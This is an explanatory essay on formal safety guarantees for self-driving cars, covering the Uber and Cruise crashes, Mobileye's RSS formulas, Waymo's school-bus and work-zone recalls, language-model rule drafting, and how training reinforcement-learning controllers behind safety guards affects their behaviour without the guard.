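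| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over and drags her along the road |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheel speeds triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) |

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the rule that made the car move again. After a collision, the rule had the car either stay where it was or pull over, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The frontal impact should have led to an emergency stop, but the software recorded a side impact, for which the rule required the car to pull over.

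Exponent traced the mistake to the last sensor readings before the impact. The car's own body blocked most of the lidar's view of the woman, leaving only a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software used this incomplete track to decide where the impact had happened. The map was also wrong. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the rule would have let it stay, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled.

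Exponent concluded that the first impact may have been unavoidable. Koopman disagrees, because Exponent's own calculation shows that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented it. The dragging is less disputed. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### Correct rules with wrong inputs

In both crashes, a written rule worked as its designers intended but received a wrong input. Uber's software delayed braking in what it classed as an emergency, and Cruise's pulled over after what it classed as a side impact. A proof that the code followed these rules would have succeeded without preventing either crash. Uber's rule was also a problem in Tempe, because it would have delayed emergency braking by a second even with the right label.

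The San Francisco crash is particularly awkward for supporters of guards, because pulling over was Cruise's fallback. A Simplex proof assumes that the fallback controller is safe from every recoverable state. But the software chose the manoeuvre using the same perception that had just failed, and it could not represent a person trapped under the car.

### Independent sensors

One option is to give the guard its own sensors. The Volvo's automatic braking, which Uber had disabled, used a separate radar and camera. Volvo simulated the crash with this system active, using 20 variations of how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

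This is good evidence for a second system, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Volvo had also designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of its approach. The second system still had to recognise a pedestrian, but it did so without Uber's labels or Uber's rule about lost history.

Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands from the two systems. Engineers solved both problems after the crash, so the Volvo system could probably have been running all along.

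In San Francisco, the car finally stopped after a check on its wheels detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement. This check didn't need to recognise a person, and according to Koopman the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. But it triggered four seconds after the car had started to move again. An independent sensor has to measure something that changes before the harm occurs, and the wheel speeds changed only because the car was already dragging her.

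### Fallback rules that allow for doubt

Designers can also write rules that consider several interpretations of the sensor data. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes that the system infer a set of states that could explain the data, then choose its action for the riskiest one. In Tempe, the set could have included a stationary object, a vehicle in the next lane and a person crossing. If the car had acted on the riskiest of these, the person crossing, it could have started braking several seconds earlier.

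The set of possibilities the guard considers has to include what is happening. Uber's designers had left out people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, so a cautious choice among the paths their software considered might not have helped. A car that always acts on the worst possibility will also brake for many harmless objects. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45.

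Cruise's software handled doubtful labels after a collision by treating everything that wasn't a vehicle as a pedestrian, so losing the label "pedestrian" didn't affect the decision to pull over. The software had no similar rule for doubt about where the impact was. A cautious rule has to cover every input that can change the action, including the map.

Koopman recommends a simple rule for such cases: the car shouldn't move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, so a short wait would have let them see what had happened. A stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, and San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for this. A few seconds' delay is clearly worth it after a collision with an unidentified object, but on a motorway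 or a level crossing, staying still could be more dangerous than moving.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can compare each image with the training data and raise an alarm if the image differs too much. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a related test on a camera-guided robot arm for capturing space debris. Monitors detected faults that the researchers had deliberately introduced, and tests on real hardware revealed limitations that had not appeared in simulation. Because the researchers chose the faults, the test doesn't show how well monitors detect faults that nobody anticipated.

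False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, which is too often for a car to brake hard each time. A less sensitive monitor would miss more unusual scenes. No monitor of this kind can detect a mistake on an image that looks ordinary.

In both crashes, a monitor could have detected warning signs without examining the images. Uber's software kept changing its label for one object as the car approached it. Cruise's software had tracked the woman for 36 seconds and lost her just after another car hit her a few feet away. A person can't suddenly disappear, so a rule could require the car to assume that a pedestrian it has lost track of is still nearby.

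Engineers have to think of such a rule in advance, and they may dismiss the situation as too unlikely. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through the San Francisco crash in terms such as "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical".

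## Are the written rules complete?

Even if the model is accurate and the sensors never make a mistake, a guard enforces only the rules that someone has written. The stopping-distance rule in our example keeps the car from hitting an obstacle, but the car can obey it and still drive past a school bus while children are getting off.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver assistance and self-driving systems, has tried to write down what a car owes to everyone else in traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their proposal Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

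1. Don't run into the vehicle in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will never cause a crash, but the car can still be involved in one. A car with traffic on every side can't stop other cars from hitting it, and could avoid that risk only by staying parked. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. If every road user kept to the rules and the assumptions behind them, there would be no crashes.

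### The following-distance formula

The first rule requires a minimum gap between a car and the one in front:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest assumed braking by the front car. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

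Our car travels at 20 m/s, responds in 0.5 s, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². The first three terms add up to 10 + 0.25 + 44.1 = 54.35 m, the same distance that the Simplex guard required before a fixed obstacle. But the car in front is also moving at 20 m/s, and if it brakes at 8 m/s², it travels another 400/16 = 25 m before it stops. The minimum gap is therefore 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 m.

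If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. An induction like the one for Simplex shows that a car that always follows this rule never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves the rule for single-lane traffic with KeYmaera X and derives Python code from the model for tests in simulation. RSS can also work as a guard, as in slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, where it checks each action that an "AI-based planner" proposes.

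### Braking rates as policy choices

The answer depends heavily on two numbers that the formula doesn't supply. In the table, both cars travel at 20 m/s and only the assumed braking changes.

| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Weakest braking by our car (m/s²) | Minimum gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 21.0 |
| 8 | 5 | 29.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 34.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 40.4 |
| No limit | 5 | 54.4 |

For comparison, a driver who stays two seconds behind the car in front leaves 40 m at this speed.

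The last row treats the car in front as if it could stop instantly. This is the most cautious assumption, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it would make normal traffic impossible. If the assumed maximum braking is lower, the proof fails whenever the car in front brakes harder than that, and the car behind can't know how good those brakes are. The researchers conclude that regulators should set the values. Mobileye's *Responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road* suggests that countries could choose different values, as they do with speed limits.

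A car 25 m behind another could count as safe in a country where the rule is based on the front car braking at up to 6 m/s², and unsafe in one where the figure is 8 m/s². Engineers can measure how hard cars brake, but they can't measure how rare a hard-braking car must be before the rule may ignore it. That depends on how much risk people will accept to keep traffic moving, so the safety proof rests partly on a political decision.

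### Koopman's criticisms

When the 2017 paper came out, Philip Koopman told EE Times that he applauded Mobileye for starting with a rigorous approach but would be surprised if some of its assumptions held in the real world. Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, warned that computer scientists and test engineers mean different things by "provably safe".

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) later examined the formula in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. They found that it compares only the places where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before then. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the work, and one of the three researchers worked there.

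Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, but ours can brake at 8 m/s² and the one in front at only 4 m/s². Our car would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. During the half-second response time, however, our car gains 0.75 m on the other. Our car is then travelling at 21 m/s and the one in front at 18 m/s, and ours gains another 1.13 m before braking brings the speeds level. The cars therefore collide unless the initial gap is at least 1.9 m.

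The 2017 proof is correct under its assumption that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one, but it doesn't cover the case where the rear car brakes harder. Koopman and colleagues added terms to the formula to cover that case.

Their other criticisms are harder to fix with algebra. Braking depends on the slope, the bend, the tyres and the surface under each wheel. The front car might also stop faster than any brakes allow, such as when a boulder falls in front of it. For two cars at 25 m/s, they calculate that the gap needed ranges from 1.4 m, when our car has excellent grip and the one in front has little, to 727 m, when our car is on ice and the one in front isn't. About 40 m is enough if our car can brake at 0.6 g and the other at no more than 1 g (g is 9.8 m/s²).

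Few people would accept a car that always left a 727 m gap. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the possible conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. The car would estimate which set applies and use the corresponding distance. It could also assume a hazard it hasn't confirmed, such as ice on a bridge when the air is close to freezing.

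This keeps the car useful on a dry road, but the proof now holds only if the car has picked the right set. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but argue that it is easier to manage there. That seems right, though the choice of set still needs the same kind of statistical evidence as a perception contract.

In *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, Mobileye defends RSS by saying that it published the model to start a debate and that nobody had offered an alternative. It argues that without a model, companies could only boast about their sensors and test miles. This is a good argument for having written rules, but it doesn't show that RSS's five rules are enough. None of them requires a car to wait for a school bus, stay out of a lane closed by traffic cones or obey a police officer. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) rewrites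 RSS as formal obligations and permissions so that engineers can derive their consequences, but it too leaves out general traffic law.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's cars have had trouble with these situations, though their crash rates are far below those of human drivers. Waymo says that a learned driver proposes paths and a separate onboard layer checks them against physical limits and traffic laws.

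In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), after media reports. Waymo's cars had been passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, Waymo explained that it had designed its software to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A car would stop for a school bus, detect that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

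The feature already existed, but it caused this behaviour only after a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software more often classified the car as being in the way.

Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks keeping out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

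Officials were not satisfied. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at the times when children get on and off buses, as requested in a letter that listed 19 cases in Austin, Texas. Waymo refused to suspend service and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed its fixes were sufficient.

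Waymo cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on 12 January 2026. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

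In this case the car did what a cautious design should do when it is unsure, and a person made the mistake. Reordering the car's priorities couldn't have prevented it, because the person's wrong answer removed the reason to stay stopped.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Bot Mutiny (2026), a blog about robot incidents, adds that the total number isn't public and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

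These facts show that the fix didn't end the problem, but not how much it helped. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after the fix. Most of the incidents could have happened in the longer period after the fix even if they had become much rarer. To settle the question, NHTSA would have to publish, for each period, the number of incidents and how often the cars met a stopped school bus.

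### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Cars driving into closed lanes led to a second series of recalls. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

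Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) reports that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June to detect and avoid these zones.

The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

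California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from operating or testing its autonomous cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. In a statement to KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*), the DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo soon stopped its freeway trips in the rest of the country too.

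Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports the two recalls that came later in November. Rivers puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and by the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the recall.

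Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways is a reliable remedy because it needs no new rule about cones or signs. It also implies that Waymo didn't yet trust its software to recognise a closed lane and stay out of it.

### Which part failed?

To prevent the next incident, an engineer needs to know whether a rule was missing or the system failed to detect something, such as a traffic cone, before deciding whether to add a rule or improve perception. The public record seldom distinguishes between these causes.

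Waymo's filing for the June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the fault to giving the wrong priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves unclear whether the fault was in decision-making, perception or both. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, for an earlier recall over collisions with gates and chains, is just as vague, attributing the fault to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded.

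A recall over flooded roads is a clearer case. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane that could be too deep to cross, then slow down without stopping. Since the car had detected the water, the fault seems to lie in its decision to keep driving.

The school bus filing gives the fullest explanation. It suggests that the fault came from the interaction between the software's predictions and its order of priorities. The order was wrong all along but did no visible harm until the predictions changed. The new predictions may even have been more accurate on average. The filing doesn't state whether a neural network made them, or whether the priorities were written in code or learned.

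The filing also doesn't mention the onboard layer that checks paths against traffic laws. That layer may have had no rule about staying stopped for a school bus, a rule with a faulty exception, or a correct rule but wrong information about the bus. The layer may also have worked differently in 2025. The filing doesn't show which of these is true, so the recalls are evidence that the combined system broke traffic rules, but they can't show whether a written rule or a learned component caused the violations.

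### When two rules conflict

In the school bus fault, one reasonable rule required the car to stay where it was, and another required it to move.

RSS avoids such conflicts by design. It sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration for each nearby vehicle, so the car can always satisfy every limit by following the strictest one. For example, if one vehicle limits the car to 1 m/s² and another requires it to brake at 3 m/s², braking at 3 m/s² satisfies both.

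This stops working when one rule sets a lower limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that a car should speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. If the car in front brakes at the same moment, no action satisfies both rules.

A police officer's signal may or may not conflict with a traffic light. If the light is green and the officer signals stop, there is no conflict. A green light permits a car to go but doesn't require it to, so the car can follow the stricter instruction and wait. If the light is red and the officer waves the car through, the instructions conflict, because the light forbids the car to move and the officer requires it to.

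A guard that enforced both rules would have no permitted action and would switch to its fallback. If the fallback was to stay stopped, the car would block the junction that the officer was trying to clear. A safety proof might not reveal this problem, because a rule that permits no action can still be proved safe. Engineers therefore also have to prove that some action is always available.

The November recall concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. If the light was green, following the stricter instruction would have kept a car stopped, provided that it recognised the officer's signal. The description doesn't distinguish cars that missed the signal from cars that recognised it but gave priority to the light.

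One way to resolve conflicts is a ranked rulebook, which lists the rules in order of importance. The car compares its possible actions on the first rule and discards any that break it more than necessary. It compares those that remain on the second rule, and so on down the list. A short rulebook might be:

1. Don't hit anyone.
2. Obey police officers.
3. Stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on.
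4. Obey traffic lights.
5. Don't hold up priority vehicles.

When an officer waves the car through a red light and the junction is clear, waiting breaks rule 2 and going breaks rule 4, so the car goes. When the car is in front of a school bus with its signals on, moving breaks rule 3 and waiting may break rule 5, so it waits. Swapping rules 3 and 5 would reproduce the behaviour in Waymo's recall.

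Engineers can check a ranking without knowing how good the predictions are. The school bus decision depends on two yes-or-no facts, whether the bus has its signals on and whether the car seems to be in the way. Of the four possible combinations, the car must stay stopped in the two where the signals are on. The swapped rulebook fails when both facts are true. Checking all four combinations would reveal this failure, even if the software had never produced that combination in use. But this check works only if the decision is written in a form that engineers can examine. If a neural network weighs the two facts internally, engineers would have to verify the network, and the size limits described earlier would apply.

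A strict ranking has a weakness of its own, because the smallest gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one. If "avoid other vehicles" ranks above "stay out of closed lanes", a car could drive through a row of cones to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of touching the truck beside it. The June filing's phrase about giving other hazards the wrong priority is consistent with this kind of fault but doesn't establish it.

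The obvious fix is to ignore risks below some threshold. Choosing that threshold is a policy decision, like choosing the braking rates. Mobileye argues that regulators must define the "reasonable risk" for a car's driving decisions, since no physical fact determines it.

### Drafting rules with language models

Traffic codes, driving manuals and accident reports already cover most of what the five RSS rules omit, but they are written in ordinary language, and a guard or verifier needs this information in a form that a computer can check. In their research agenda of October 2026, Zheng and colleagues call this the specification bottleneck and propose using language models to help clear it.

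Two existing tools, TARGET and SAFE, create driving scenarios from documents. TARGET uses a language model to translate traffic regulations into a small formal language made for the purpose. Ordinary software checks the translation against the rules of that language, then finds a suitable road and fills in the details to produce a test scenario. SAFE starts from accident reports and their road sketches. A model extracts who was involved and what happened, and SAFE then recreates the crash in simulation.

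Zheng and colleagues recommend a process in which the model only proposes rules. An independent checker looks for errors and returns them to the model for another attempt, and people review the result. Each rule is linked to the sentence it came from and to the tests and monitors that depend on it. If a state changed its school bus law, engineers could use these links to find every rule, test and monitor that needed to change.

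Language models are well suited to finding rules that people forgot. A model that has processed the traffic code and a thousand accident reports is likely to list school buses, flooded roads and police officers. A reviewer can dismiss a superfluous suggestion in a few minutes. Getting each rule exactly right is harder. Zheng and colleagues warn that a draft can be a valid formula and still misstate the requirement, omit an exception or assume something untrue about the physical system.

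### How engineers could catch a wrong draft

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that shows its signals and to remain stopped. Suppose a language model produces this draft:

signals on → the car's speed reaches zero

The draft leaves out the second half of the law. A car that stops for one second and then drives past the children satisfies it, and that is close to what Waymo's cars did. Some checks would miss the error:

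| Check | Result for the faulty draft |
|---|---|
| Is the formula well formed? | Passes |
| Can a car satisfy it? | Passes |
| Does it conflict with "don't hold up priority vehicles"? | Passes, because the car may stop and then move away |
| Does it reject recorded violations? | Fails, if the records include a car that stopped and then drove on |
| Does a person agree with examples of what it allows? | Fails, if the examples include such a car |

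The third check is misleading because the faulty draft produces no conflict and so looks better than a correct one. A correct draft would conflict with the rule about priority vehicles, which would alert engineers that they had to rank the two rules. Zheng and colleagues list detecting and resolving conflicting requirements among the open questions.

The fourth check is strong but depends on past violations. After the first citations, Waymo had recordings that would have exposed the faulty draft, but before its cars were on the road it might have had none. Reports about human drivers could supply some of the missing examples, since people also illegally pass school buses.

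A solver can produce the examples for the last check. Engineers could have it find the shortest run in which a car obeys the draft and still passes the bus while the bus's signals are on. A reviewer who would overlook two missing words in a formula might immediately notice that the car in the example drives past the stop arm.

Engineers could also have two models draft the rule separately, then use a solver to find a case where the drafts disagree. If one draft requires the car's speed to reach zero and the other requires it to stay at zero, the solver can find the case of a car that stops and then drives on, and a person decides which draft is right. This check fails if both models omit the same thing, which is likely when they were trained on similar text.

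The agenda gives no error rate for such drafts, and the software studies described earlier are discouraging about both AI systems and people. For now, a language model is useful for producing a longer list of candidate rules, but a person who knows the law still needs to check what each rule would let a car do.

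## Does training with a guard change what the learned controller does?

The Simplex proof holds for any network, including one that has learned nothing about safety. Designers often leave the guard on during training to prevent accidents while the network is still trying actions more or less at random. The network therefore learns from experience in which requesting a dangerous action never causes an accident.

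### Why a network can come to depend on a guard

Suppose the car that starts 80 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s earns a reward equal to its speed every half second, and the guard brakes whenever the network's request would leave too little room to stop. A reckless network always requests full acceleration, while a careful one requests acceleration when the guard would allow it and full braking otherwise.

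The two cars move identically while the guard is on. At 59 m and 22 m/s, for example, the reckless network requests acceleration, but the guard brakes instead, and the car slows to 19.5 m/s and earns 19.5. The careful network requests braking and also earns 19.5. Both cars stop 10 cm from the obstacle with the same total, so training does not favor the careful network. The reckless one may be easier to learn, since its output never changes. If someone switches the guard off, the careful network's car still stops 10 cm short, while the reckless network's car hits the obstacle at 26.8 m/s (97 km/h).

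Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write the reward behind a guard as

r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Here s is the state, a is the network's proposal and φ(s, a) is the action that the guard passes on. The proposal affects the reward only through φ, so proposals that the guard replaces with the same action lead to the same reward.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because the learner can learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how to avoid danger. This is a fair description as long as the guard remains in place.

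An obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each override. In this example, the guard overrides the reckless network ten times before the car stops and never overrides the careful one, so even a tiny penalty makes the careful network score higher than the reckless one. In experiments, penalties often help, but not always.

### Switching the guard off

In the most thorough experiment, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers and tested each finished controller with and without its guard. The three simulated tasks were keeping a pendulum upright, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. The spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from its target, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.2 m/s on arrival.

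Some guards switched to a fallback controller, as in Simplex, and others made the smallest safe correction, like a barrier function filter. Each type had an "explicit" version, which used a safe region defined in advance, and an "implicit" version, which simulated the fallback controller to check whether it could recover. The table gives the results for implicit Simplex with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from actions its current network has chosen.

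| Task | Penalty for overrides in training | Success with guard | Success without guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2D docking | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The pendulum networks performed just as well without the guard, because it no longer had to intervene by the end of training. In 2D docking, the networks depended heavily on the guard, and the penalty reduced this dependence but didn't remove it. In 3D docking, networks trained with the penalty did just as well without the guard. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a guard always risks dependence, and that the random numbers used in training partly determine whether a particular network becomes dependent.

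They recommend explicit Simplex as the guard least likely to cause dependence. In 2D docking, when training included no penalty for guard overrides, removing this guard barely changed the success rate, from 85% to 83%. But success only means that the spacecraft docked. Without the guard, these networks broke a speed limit on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Networks trained with neither a guard nor a penalty broke it on 132 of 261 steps, so the guard probably didn't cause the speeding. It masked the speeding, which nothing in the reward discouraged. With the override penalty, the average fell to about one step per run.

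Another design recorded the guard's action in the training data as if the network had chosen it, instead of penalising the override. This performed badly with PPO on the pendulum. The guard still had to intervene on about 28 of 200 steps, and without the guard, the pendulum passed its limit after 65 steps on average. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the corrections kept the network from exploring enough near the limit.

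The same design did not make networks dependent on the guard in the pendulum task when they were trained with SAC, an algorithm that explores more and can learn from actions chosen by earlier versions of the network. The researchers generally found less dependence with SAC, but this is weak evidence in its favour. In 2D docking with explicit Simplex, no group of SAC networks docked in more than 6% of runs, so removing the guard could not have lowered their success rate by much.

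### Snake with and without a shield

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a similar test on a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which a player can win by collecting apples or by cutting off the other snake. The shield blocks turns with too high a risk of collision. The table shows wins in 1,000 games for a network whose rewards encouraged it to take risks.

| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
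|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, with a penalty of 100 per blocked action | 776 | 919 |

The three networks look equally good with the shield on, so a company that tested only the complete system would not discover that one of them plays much worse without the shield.

The penalty recovered less than half of the lost wins. The paper's explanation is that the penalty applies to a turn that might lead to a collision several moves later, while a network without a shield learns from the collision itself. What makes a turn dangerous may be harder to learn from the penalty alone.

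### Removing the shield gradually

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They used six small grid worlds in which the learner can't see the full state. In one, a rover must cross the grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy, but gets only noisy information about its position and battery. The shield gives the learner a list of safe actions instead of correcting unsafe ones.

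After 1,000 training episodes, the researchers either removed the shield at once or phased it out by applying it with a probability that fell gradually from 1 to 0. When the shield was inactive, a forbidden action could take effect and earn a negative reward. The table averages the six tasks over 5,000 episodes, each of which can contain at most one violation.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
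|---|---|---|
| Never used | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept | 0 | 0 |

The rewards after gradual removal were close to those of learners that kept the shield. One reason is that the shield lets the learner succeed early in training, whereas a learner that keeps crashing may never discover the reward at the end. In a maze of traps, random choices led to a crash after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with it.

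These results are compatible with those of Hamilton and colleagues, who froze each network before removing its guard. Carr and colleagues let theirs keep learning, so the networks could correct their mistakes. When Carr and colleagues removed the shield suddenly, there were many violations in their tasks too, so the networks had come to depend on it. The success of gradual removal shows that a network can unlearn this dependence with more training.

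### A 2026 comparison without a guard

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that choose both an action and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce computing and communication. A guard takes over if it predicts that the system will tilt or move too far, and each override deducts 100 points from the network's score.

Control got worse without the guard and its penalty. The average interval fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a pole balanced on a cart. A measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for a simulated quadrotor. But these networks appear to have trained without the guard from the start, so the comparison shows that the guard helped training, but not what happens when it is removed from a finished network.

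Other results in the study give more evidence about how much the networks depended on the guard. Under normal conditions, the guard overrode the best networks on about 2% of steps or fewer. When a constant force equal to a quarter of the motor's maximum pushed on the pendulum, overrides rose to 88.5% of steps. Every run still ended safely, but the guard was choosing most of the actions. Similarly, when the researchers fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.4 seconds, the guard intervened on 80.6% of steps and in effect replaced the network.

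A low override rate in ordinary use is good evidence that a network can handle ordinary conditions, but not that it can handle unusual ones, where a second layer of protection would be most useful.

### What the remedies cost

Override penalties are easy to add, but they can make a network too cautious. A network that can't estimate the guard's limit exactly has to stay well inside it to avoid the penalty, so our car would drive more slowly. When Haroon and colleagues trained PPO networks with the 100-point penalty, some updated their action every 0.05 seconds, the shortest interval allowed, and avoided every override. Others used longer intervals and triggered the guard on up to 80% of steps. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

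Penalising dangerous actions without blocking them also can't replace the guard. When Haroon and colleagues tried this, the best quadrotor networks exceeded the tilt limit on 35% of steps.

Retraining on overridden cases, as in Neural Simplex, gives the network more information than a penalty does. Hamilton and colleagues describe this method as a promising next step but didn't test it. At the time, the method worked only with algorithms like SAC that can learn from actions the current network didn't choose. It also needs an accurate simulator, which engineers often trust less than any other part of the system.

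Gradually removing the guard during training allows some safety violations. There were only 27 in 5,000 episodes in Carr and colleagues' tasks, but 27 crashes would be unacceptable with real cars, so engineers would have to do this training in simulation. They would also need simulation to train with no guard and a penalty for each safety violation. That method was consistently among the best in Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, but they recommend a guard with an override penalty when training has to be safe.

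### Keeping the guard on permanently

Oh and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a network's dependence on its guard is not a drawback if the same guard stays on after training. They prove that the best network trained behind a perfect guard, when used with that guard, gets as much long-run reward as the best safe controller. A perfect guard blocks every unsafe action and nothing else.

The idea behind the result is that a perfect guard never changes the actions of a safe controller, so it doesn't rule out any good solution. Any guarded network also acts as some safe controller would, so it can't do better than the best safe controller.

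Oh and colleagues tested this on two tasks with a simulated car. Their guard checked each action by simulating whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. No violations occurred in any of the five training runs per task, and the rewards matched or exceeded those of networks trained without a guard.

A network trained without its guard may also keep choosing unsafe actions in operation, making the system switch abruptly between the network's commands and the guard's. In an early Snake experiment with a simpler learner, both players had the guard on during play, but the one trained with it won 96 of 100 games and the one trained without it won 54. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls using the same guard in training and operation critical, because the network learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

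This is a convincing case for training with a guard that will stay on. However, the theorem applies to the network and guard together, not to the network alone. It also requires a perfect guard, and Oh and colleagues say that the standard method of computing one doesn't scale beyond six continuous dimensions. For larger systems, designers usually have to accept a guard that either blocks some safe actions or lacks a proof.

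### Guards that stop the system from finishing

A safety proof only rules out accidents, so it also holds for a car that never moves. Our car gets stuck 10 cm from the obstacle because half a second of full acceleration would carry it 25 cm, and the guard rejects that request every time. If the obstacle is a parked van and the car can't reverse or steer around it, the passenger never arrives.

The designer can also write the specification to require that the learner reach a goal. Carr and colleagues warn that a shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. They therefore use shields that also keep the learner out of dead ends, which are states from which it can't be guaranteed to reach its goal. If the learner keeps trying every permitted action, it will reach the goal with probability 1, but there is no limit on how long this takes. In a task where the learner has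 to reach a door while a faster robot chases it, choosing randomly among the actions the shield permitted succeeded in only 8% of episodes.

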